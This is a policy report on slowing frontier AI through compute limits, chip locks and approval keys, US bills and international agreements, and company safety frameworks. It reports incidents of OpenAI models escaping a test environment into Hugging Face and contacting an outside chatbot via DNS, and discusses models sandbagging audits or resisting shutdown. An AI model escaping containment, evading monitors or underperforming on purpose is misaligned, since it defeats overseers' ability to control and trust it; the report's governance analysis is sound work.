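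The evidence for such a strong effect is thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates the trend by five powers of ten. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to grow. Under a long freeze, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do. A freeze might therefore slow progress most in its first years, before researchers adjusted.

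### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Researchers have to test new methods, which takes a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A throttle on every chip would slow all of those experiments, whereas a cap on the size of a single run would not affect many of them.

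In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled the case where experiments are the only bottleneck to efficiency gains. The growth rate of efficiency then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Eventually, halving compute growth halves efficiency growth, and freezing compute brings efficiency growth close to zero.

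One model estimates how slower compute growth would affect METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. OpenAI's projections at the time showed its compute growing more slowly from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays the first AI system with a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years if the system has to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

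To check the model, the researchers compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and of Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the link between compute and capability but does not test the assumption that experiments are the only bottleneck. That assumption also rules out the case that most worries advocates of a slowdown, in which AI systems do so much research that methods improve rapidly without more compute.

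Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. Their model includes a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a laboratory short of compute can largely make up for it with more or better researchers, for example by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful work. With equal weight on compute *K* and labour *L*, research effort is

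(½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Two values of σ show how much it matters. *K* and *L* both start at 1:

| Change | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A throttle cuts compute to a tenth | 43% of the original | 18% of the original |
| Compute stays fixed and labour grows a thousandfold | 266 times the original | Just under twice the original |

In the first column of results, the laboratory could make up for the throttle with 2.8 times as much labour, but in the second, no amount of labour would be enough.

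Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as a frontier run. They therefore made a second estimate, which counts how many frontier-sized experiments a company can afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. This estimate puts σ at about zero, meaning labour cannot replace experiments.

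The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The later estimate for OpenAI puts experimental compute at nine times that of final training runs.

The second version also implies that if a regulator capped the size of frontier runs but let companies keep buying chips, methods might improve faster than before, because companies could run more and more experiments near the cap. A limit on total compute would not have this side effect.

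### When AI systems do the research

Human researchers are scarce, but an AI system that could do their work would run in as many copies as the available chips allowed. The researcher Tom Davidson has worked with several groups of co-authors to model recursive self-improvement, in which AI accelerates its own development. Their work also covers an economic feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money to pay for more chips. A freeze on compute would stop the economic loop, but AI systems could still improve their own methods.

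Cunningham and colleagues build on this work and ask when progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in compute or human labour, which is the situation a perfect freeze would create. They find that it happens if

return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The first term is about 1, because efficiency and total research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The last term is about 6.5, the number of index points a model gains when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research output by about 15 per cent.

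The current productivity gain per point is probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider that very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point, compounded.

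These numbers can be used to illustrate roughly how long the 10²⁴ cap in the earlier example would hold if governments also froze total compute and the number of human researchers stayed the same. Efficiency triples each year at first, and the cap holds until efficiency has risen a hundredfold. Without help from AI, progress would slow a great deal. Research effort has grown so fast that all past effort equals only about eleven months of work at the current rate. If each doubling of total effort doubles efficiency, a hundredfold gain would take 90 years.

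The wait would be shorter if researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's results, a possibility that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes in its model. Past progress would then have depended less on adding researchers, so it would suffer less when their number stopped growing. The last column below assumes that doubling research effort raises the rate of discovery by only about 40 per cent:

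| Gain in research output per index point | Years to a hundredfold gain, no duplication | Years with heavy duplication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 16 |
| 9% (the rough current estimate) | 13 | 7 |
| About 15% (the threshold) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.4 |

At the threshold, the cap lasts exactly as long as in the first calculation, where efficiency kept tripling regardless. A freeze becomes more effective over time below the threshold and less effective above it.

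The gain per point will probably change. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the gain could fall if AI helps with only part of the work. If training has two necessary steps that each take half the compute, and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the total only halves.

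An experiment by METR suggests that AI agents doing research still run out of ideas quickly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup, and returns to spending on it fell much more slowly.

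It is uncertain whether AI research is still below the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists behind the 15 per cent figure call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ho thinks compute shortages will probably prevent the most extreme outcomes, but still sees about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year once AI research is automated. The companies have better evidence. According to Globaia, METR assessed the acceleration of research at Anthropic in October 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

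### Rules on how companies divide their compute

The AI Futures Project has proposed rules that would restrict how a company uses its compute without limiting the total. One would require a company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.

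Auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since many projects are both. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of the safety work, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their real production methods out of the safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less useful. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raising it once the rules work.

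Companies might also use the customer share to improve their models, for instance by paying another firm to generate training data and send it back. The proposal would forbid them from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

A fixed share delays growth, which then resumes. Suppose a company now spends half its compute on capabilities, and the rule cuts that to 10 per cent, counting some benefit from the safety research. If the company's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it makes up for the fivefold cut in about seven months. The delay would be longer if the shortage of experiments slowed the search for better methods. But unless the regulator kept tightening the shares, the company would gradually regain the lost compute as it added chips. The AI Futures Project therefore wants regulators to measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the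 shares. Companies might make their models underperform on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by fine-tuning the models on research tasks.

A second rule would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The effect would depend on how fast models were improving. If the relevant capability doubled every nine months, the newest model they could use for research would be one doubling behind the newest model overall. If it doubled every month, the gap would be nine doublings, making the permitted model about 500 times weaker.

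The group's modelling suggests that the age rule would allow faster progress than the compute shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. This seems better, because the most capable systems are the most dangerous and can also do the most useful safety work. The rule would delay when a model could sabotage research or train a successor to share its aims. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to oppose the rule, because they would expect it to change little.

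However, the age rule doesn't stop human researchers or limit the size of training runs. It also requires auditors to examine what AI systems are doing inside a company and decide whether it counts as AI research. Checking how much compute goes to customers is simpler, though auditors would still have to confirm that the work was really for customers.

### Inference and distillation under a training cap

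Under a cap on training, a company could still run its existing models for longer or in more copies. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the amount of research an AI workforce can do depends on model quality and inference compute. Their figures imply that after a tenfold cut in training compute, a company would need about 9 to 90 times as much inference compute to do the same amount of research. This range is very uncertain because it combines studies of different tasks and model generations.

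A cap on training compute therefore leaves a gap, since companies can still use more inference, but this is expensive and they pay again for every new task. *The Closing Window* adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, only large data centres can produce them, and a regulator would probably already be monitoring those. This argument is weaker for a model that is dangerous without much extra inference, because a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A freeze on all compute would cover both training and inference, though engineers could still find ways to run models with less compute.

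Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT. If a cap also counted only the small model's training, a company could distil a large model trained before the cap into a series of smaller ones that each complied with it. Regulators could partly close this loophole by also counting the compute used to generate the training data.

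If a cap on compute stopped the frontier from moving, distillation would mostly help other developers catch up. Ho notes that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not by itself let a developer with the same maximum compute go beyond its best model. The AI Futures Project argues that a limit covering only American companies would slow Chinese developers too, because they learn partly from American models. It estimates that China is about four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

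### What happens when a limit ends

A limit on the use of chips may not stop companies from buying them. When the limit ends, they may be able to use several years' worth of new chips at once, a problem known as compute overhang.

Suppose a cap keeps the largest training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years, while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. When the cap ends, a company could train with about 16 times as much compute. By the rule of 15 points per tenfold increase, a single training run would then gain about 18 points, or a year's progress at the earlier rate. The jump would be larger if some methods discovered during the cap worked well only at large scale. Companies might also have stored up training data, which they could generate during the cap if they were still allowed to run models.

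The cap still delays progress despite the overhang. Without it, the company could have used the same chips as they arrived, so its models would probably have been at least as capable by the end of the three years. The danger is that the remaining progress arrives too suddenly for anyone to test intermediate models. This danger is greater if AI systems can already do most AI research, because the released chips could support a much larger AI workforce as well as a larger training run. The AI Futures Project compares unused compute to "dry tinder" and has suggested "mutually assured compute destruction" for international agreements, but it thinks a domestic limit needs such a mechanism less.

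Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chip production, or by requiring that new chips be unable to train models. They could also raise the cap in steps. If they let the largest runs double every six months, companies would need about two years to use the full sixteenfold increase. But this requires the regulator to stay in control until the end. If a government withdrew and the limit collapsed, companies could use all their chips at once.

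## How keys and throttles would depend on law and treaties

A locked chip can block an unapproved training run, but only if developers use it. Legislators would have to make locks compulsory, decide what happens to chips without them, appoint the key holders and set the grounds for refusing a run. They would also need courts to hear appeals and penalties for evasion. The United States has no such law. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that no single federal law governs the development or use of AI there. The main AI bills before Congress in late 2026 would give officials power over companies or help officials track chips, but would not require a lock on training.

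### One refused run

Suppose an American company wants to do the 10²⁶ FLOP run from the earlier examples, which takes 29 days on 100,000 chips. The law requires three of five key holders to approve it. Three refuse, so the chips don't start, and nobody has to send inspectors to the data centre that day.

The refusal works because an earlier law required the company to use locked chips for large runs. If that law covered only new chips, the company could move the run to its old ones, which would take years to replace. A government could order owners of existing chips to install a firmware lock, register the chips, or move them to data centres that inspectors visit. Owners would probably demand compensation if the order reduced the chips' value.

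The key holders also need a legal reason to refuse a run. The simplest is a limit in FLOP, because they only have to check whether the declared run exceeds it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills of this kind. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bills would restrict systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was working, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Both bills are in committee.

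The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, relies on judgement instead. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company could dispute a finding of such risk much more easily than a FLOP count.

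If the company appeals, delay hurts it, because a key gate keeps the chips idle until somebody persuades or compels the key holders to sign. An ordinary government order, by contrast, takes effect only when the company obeys or officials force it to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, puts the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000. At that price, 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion. If the chips last five years and have no other work to do, each idle day wastes about $1.7 million.

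A court might overturn the key holders' refusal to sign, but the chips would still not start without valid signatures. The holders might defy the court or live in countries where it has no authority. Legislators could give the court its own key or let it replace a holder who disobeyed, though every extra key would have to be kept secure.

The company might also ignore the refusal and train on unlocked chips. The heaviest fine in the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill discussed below, is $20 million a day. If the same fine applied here, the company would owe $580 million in fines for the 29-day run, which it might willingly pay for a model that put it ahead of its rivals. Losing the chips would cost it about five times as much and prevent a second attempt.

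### Orders to a company

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down, but it would not put a switch in any chip. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would have to carry out the order itself because the department would have no direct access to developers' servers.

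The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. An incident could be unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. It could also be an attempt by the system to resist shutdown or hide what it was doing. The department would have to consider graduated responses, including slowing the model's answers or reducing its computing power.

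A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

These powers would not stop the refused run, because a model in training has no outside users or revenue, and the department could issue an order only after an incident. The bill would probably not have covered even the event that prompted it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others.

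Orders have a large advantage over locks because they work with existing hardware. The department would have to issue its first rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, while locked chips would take years to spread. But an order works only if the company is willing to obey and able to control its own system, which might not be the case in the very emergency the bill is meant to address.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended. A similar Senate bill, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would let each company decide when to use its switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track his bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected that such a broad rule might force doctors to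 build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act and might continue without Obernolte. Her new version would add audits and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement. Regulators would learn more about how far AI was speeding up its own development, which would help them decide when to slow that development.

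### Tracking chips

The Chip Security Act deals with chips directly, but mainly to let the government find out where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to do this. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a signed reply that proves its identity. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

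The *Chip Security Act* (2025) was more ambitious when it was introduced in the US House of Representatives in May 2025. It would have required officials to study how to check what work a chip was doing and how to change the way illegally acquired chips function. By July, a House draft included a clause stating that nothing in the bill directed the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. The clause does not forbid one, so the department might still try to require it under other powers.

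The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to stop smuggling. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports that the committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, later offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* starts with an official assessment of possible security mechanisms.

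Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 3 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, though it had passed one every year for half a century. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A system of locks would need similar records, because a regulator must know who has unlocked chips to tell whether an owner has stopped using locked ones.

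### What export controls can and cannot do

Existing export control law lets the Commerce Department block or allow sales of advanced chips without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. The department has also used export controls on AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that it temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models.

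Unlike an operating licence, an export licence controls only the sale. By May 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues cite. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. If the chips had arrived and the department had then changed its mind, it could have refused further sales but could not have stopped the delivered chips from working. It could have done so if the chips had needed regularly renewed operating licences.

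Smuggling further weakens a control that applies only at the point of sale. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald, who researches chip controls, told Transformer that a single shipment can contain 10,000 chips, which smugglers relabel in a third country before sending them on.

The US government could make locks a condition of exporting chips. The condition could cover chips that contain American technology, but not those that another country designs and makes for itself. Requiring locks on chips in the United States, where most of the companies that concern advocates of a slowdown do their training, would take a domestic law.

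### When the run moves abroad

A company refused approval in the United States might rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia instead. If those chips are locked, whether the run can proceed depends on whose public keys they contain. If they contain only American keys, the run stays blocked, but Malaysia has no say over computers on its own territory. If Malaysia also has a key and can approve runs alone, it could attract business by approving runs that the United States had refused. The two countries would need a treaty that settled whose signatures count and whether each must respect the other's refusals.

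If the rented chips are unlocked, an American court can still punish the company, because its offices, staff and bank accounts are in the United States. It has less power over a foreign developer. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. Such a rule can pressure data-centre owners who want to keep buying American chips, but owners who buy elsewhere have less reason to obey.

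A slowdown in one country also gives its rivals time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Three designs for an international limit

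*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would prevent training runs above an agreed size. It would combine locks in chips, records of who owns the chips, and legal limits on making and exporting them. The paper compares these controls to a tax system, in which legislators set the rates, employers deduct tax from wages before workers receive them, and auditors later check the accounts. Similarly, governments would set a FLOP limit, locks would prevent most violations, and inspectors would look for any that got through.

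Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to revise compute limits quickly, because better training methods weaken any fixed limit. An expert panel could track how new models perform on a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever developers reached the same score with less compute. The law would have to give regulators this power. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as a precedent because it already lets the European Commission change the Act's compute thresholds without full approval from Parliament. If an American statute fixed the limit, Congress would have to pass a new law for each change.

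Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have drafted an agreement that would begin with inspectors and add hardware controls later. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, its "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and both countries would keep their own means of checking compliance. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure if they joined, and might face sanctions if they refused.

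To make these limits enforceable, the agreement would bring chips together in monitored facilities and ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 16 chips would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant controls on the chips might distinguish training from inference, so that owners could use the chips more freely with fewer inspections. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods.

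In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposed remote governors, hardware controls that would let an outside authority limit what chips do. He suggested caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running one. The second cap was meant to stop an AI system from thinking and acting much faster than people could follow. He also wanted stricter legal liability for developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems, so that they would have to pay for harm even if they had stayed within the caps.

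The size of the limit largely determines how hard it is to enforce. The last column below shows how many H100s could reach each limit in three months:

| Proposal | Training limit | What happens above it | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, lower threshold | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 3 |
| MIRI agreement, Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | 320 |
| Sanders and Casar bills | 10²⁵ FLOP | Pause until a review process exists | 3,200 |
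| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibition | 320,000 |

The Pause Button has no fixed limit, though Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that other proposals often cite.

### Limits too small to enforce

The estimate in *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that inspectors can reliably prevent secret runs only if those runs need more than about 10,000 H100s. In the table, only Aguirre's cap is above that level. A run that exceeded the MIRI agreement's Strict Threshold could fit on 40 servers with eight chips each. The 16-chip rule would make those servers illegal too, but inspectors would still have to find them.

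A training run could be illegal without being dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about a quarter of that compute. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and partly because methods will improve before any agreement takes effect.

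In three months, 10,000 hidden chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about thirty times the legal threshold, and a more realistic estimate of what the agreement could prevent. If training a dangerous system takes much more compute than that, the agreement could work even if some people cheated. If methods become thirty times as efficient, a secret project of the same size could achieve what takes about 10²⁷ FLOP today. The research restrictions are meant to delay this, but they would be harder to enforce than the limit on training because people can do research on small groups of chips.

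Aguirre's cap has the opposite problem. A developer could hardly hide 320,000 chips, but the cap permits runs ten times as large as the 29-day run. Countries that wanted a lower cap would have to accept either more intrusive inspections or the risk of missing some runs.

### Who could switch off another country's chips

Hospitals, banks and armies may come to depend on AI chips, and few governments would want a foreign authority to be able to shut those chips down. China's internet regulator raised this objection in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a hidden means of access, or "backdoor". The regulator cited American proposals to track exported chips, as well as claims that the technology to shut them down remotely already existed.

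Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, answered a few days later in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that the company's chips did not and should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to use. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, since foreign customers who fear a shutdown may buy other chips, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong.

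Nvidia has since changed its position on tracking. It belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and perhaps technically impossible. Eastland reports that on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can show American auditors where the chips are. The software Eastland describes reports locations but does not switch chips off, so the announcement did not reverse Nvidia's position on kill switches.

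Shared keys could meet part of China's objection. If five governments held keys and any three could approve a run, the United States could not block Chinese training by itself, though three allied governments could block it together. If the rule required both American and Chinese approval, each country could block the other's runs. That might reassure a government that feared a secret race, but it would alarm one worried about another country shutting down its training.

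How much trust a treaty requires also depends on what the keys control. If a chip needs a signature only for large training runs, a refusal delays a new model but leaves hospitals running. If every chip needs a regularly renewed licence to work at all, a refusal could stop essential services. A treaty that covered only large training runs would therefore require much less trust, although governments would still need a reliable way to tell training from inference.

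The manufacturer would keep power over the chips even if the approval keys were shared. If Nvidia still controls the key that signs firmware, it could release an update that bypasses the other signatures, or the US government could order it to. China would need to inspect the design and have some control over updates. The United States would want the same for chips made in China.

### Abuse and theft of the keys

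Someone who can refuse training runs can use that power to help friends or punish opponents. A government might approve runs by companies that supported it and delay runs by their competitors. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think it would create fewer than the present course does.

A recent export-control case shows why a licensing office needs rules that outsiders can check. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its list of firms that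 face export restrictions. The case does not prove favouritism.

Legislators could require key holders to publish their reasons and let a court see any secret evidence, and could make the key holders' powers expire unless renewed. The Kill Switch Act would require the Homeland Security secretary to report each order to Congress. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip export rules. These safeguards would make abuse easier to detect. They would help less if the government ignored its own courts, in which case key holders in other countries might offer better protection.

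Someone who stole the keys could use them without legal authority. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a security mechanism in exported chips would also end up in chips used by American companies, hospitals and government agencies. An attacker who found a flaw in it might be able to disable all of those chips. The objection is strongest against a single remote command that works on every chip. Licences that expire on different dates and separate keys for each batch of chips would limit the damage.

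The law would also need to provide for emergencies. Key holders should have to report a suspected theft immediately, and someone needs authority to cancel a stolen key and issue a replacement without the usual delay. Legislators must decide who pays if a hospital loses the use of its computers because a regulator mishandled a key. When drafting its rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether companies should keep backups or earlier versions of their systems ready. Any law on licensed chips would need similar precautions.

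### Smaller developers and countries

Both thresholds in the Kill Switch Act exclude most small companies, and the Frontier Act would adjust its audits to a company's revenue and resources. The MIRI agreement would affect many more people. A university with 20 H100s would have to move at least four of them to a monitored facility or, if the rules allowed it, split the chips into separate groups. Training on 16 chips for longer than 18 days would also require approval, because the run would exceed 10²² FLOP. Many research groups have no lawyers or compliance staff to prepare applications.

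A regulator could reduce the burden by giving blanket approval to routine kinds of work and providing monitored computers for small developers to rent. But if large groups of chips could operate only in approved facilities, the owners of those facilities would gain power over everyone who needed to use them. Competition law might have to guarantee access at a fair price.

Smaller countries face a similar problem, because they would follow rules made by a council on which they had no seat. Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can change quickly. A dispute between larger powers already harms some smaller countries. The Standard reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and other countries in the region, because Chinese companies had used data centres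 there to train AI models. Giving these countries a key might make an agreement more acceptable to them, but each new key holder would have to be able to protect the key and resist pressure from more powerful neighbours.

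## Why current safety frameworks leave these methods out

American law does not require locks on AI training, so companies mostly decide for themselves when to hold back a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety frameworks, which set out how they test models and choose safeguards. Anthropic's framework does not mention chip licences, approval keys or encrypted models. OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 without using any of these methods. It has since built a software gate that works much like a key gate, except that OpenAI alone decides what may pass.

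### When Anthropic would hold back a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. The version that took effect on 8 July sets four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage. The fourth concerns automated research, which comes closest to the sudden jump in capability that worries advocates of compute throttles and approval keys.

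A model crosses the fourth threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. In the earlier examples, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. At twice that pace, it would grow 225-fold (15²) in a year. By the earlier rule of 15 points per tenfold increase, the best models would then gain about 35 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of 18.

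Anthropic revised this test in July 2026 to exclude help from AI that only makes up for slower progress elsewhere, because the overall pace would not be rising. The company concedes that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop training. Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should then make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but it promises to delay its own models for this purpose in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have a comparable model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

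Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework contained a firmer promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, reasoning that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The company's board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If an outsider had held a key to Anthropic's training runs, an unsafe run would still have needed the outsider's approval after Anthropic dropped the promise.

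Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger its competitors already pose. These four approvals resemble a quorum, but all come from the company's own governance. Outside reviewers can publish criticism, which Anthropic must invite in some circumstances, but they cannot block a model.

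One of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry comes closer to shared keys. Anthropic says that once AI can automate research, a company should be able to show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Splitting a key among several people might help, but Anthropic suggests dividing up access, restricting what employees can do and monitoring them. It stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found the lists too rigid, so the absence of approval keys from its policy is only weak evidence that it considered and rejected them.

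### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. In August 2026, the company concluded from expert assessments and a few days of test results that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

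Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer so that smaller runs could test the safeguards first. OpenAI also held back many other Astra jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Managers could decide which jobs to stop based on what each was for, which a meter on a chip could not have done.

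The second pause began after an escape on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. Another AI model monitoring the run detected the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report. The resulting stop covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

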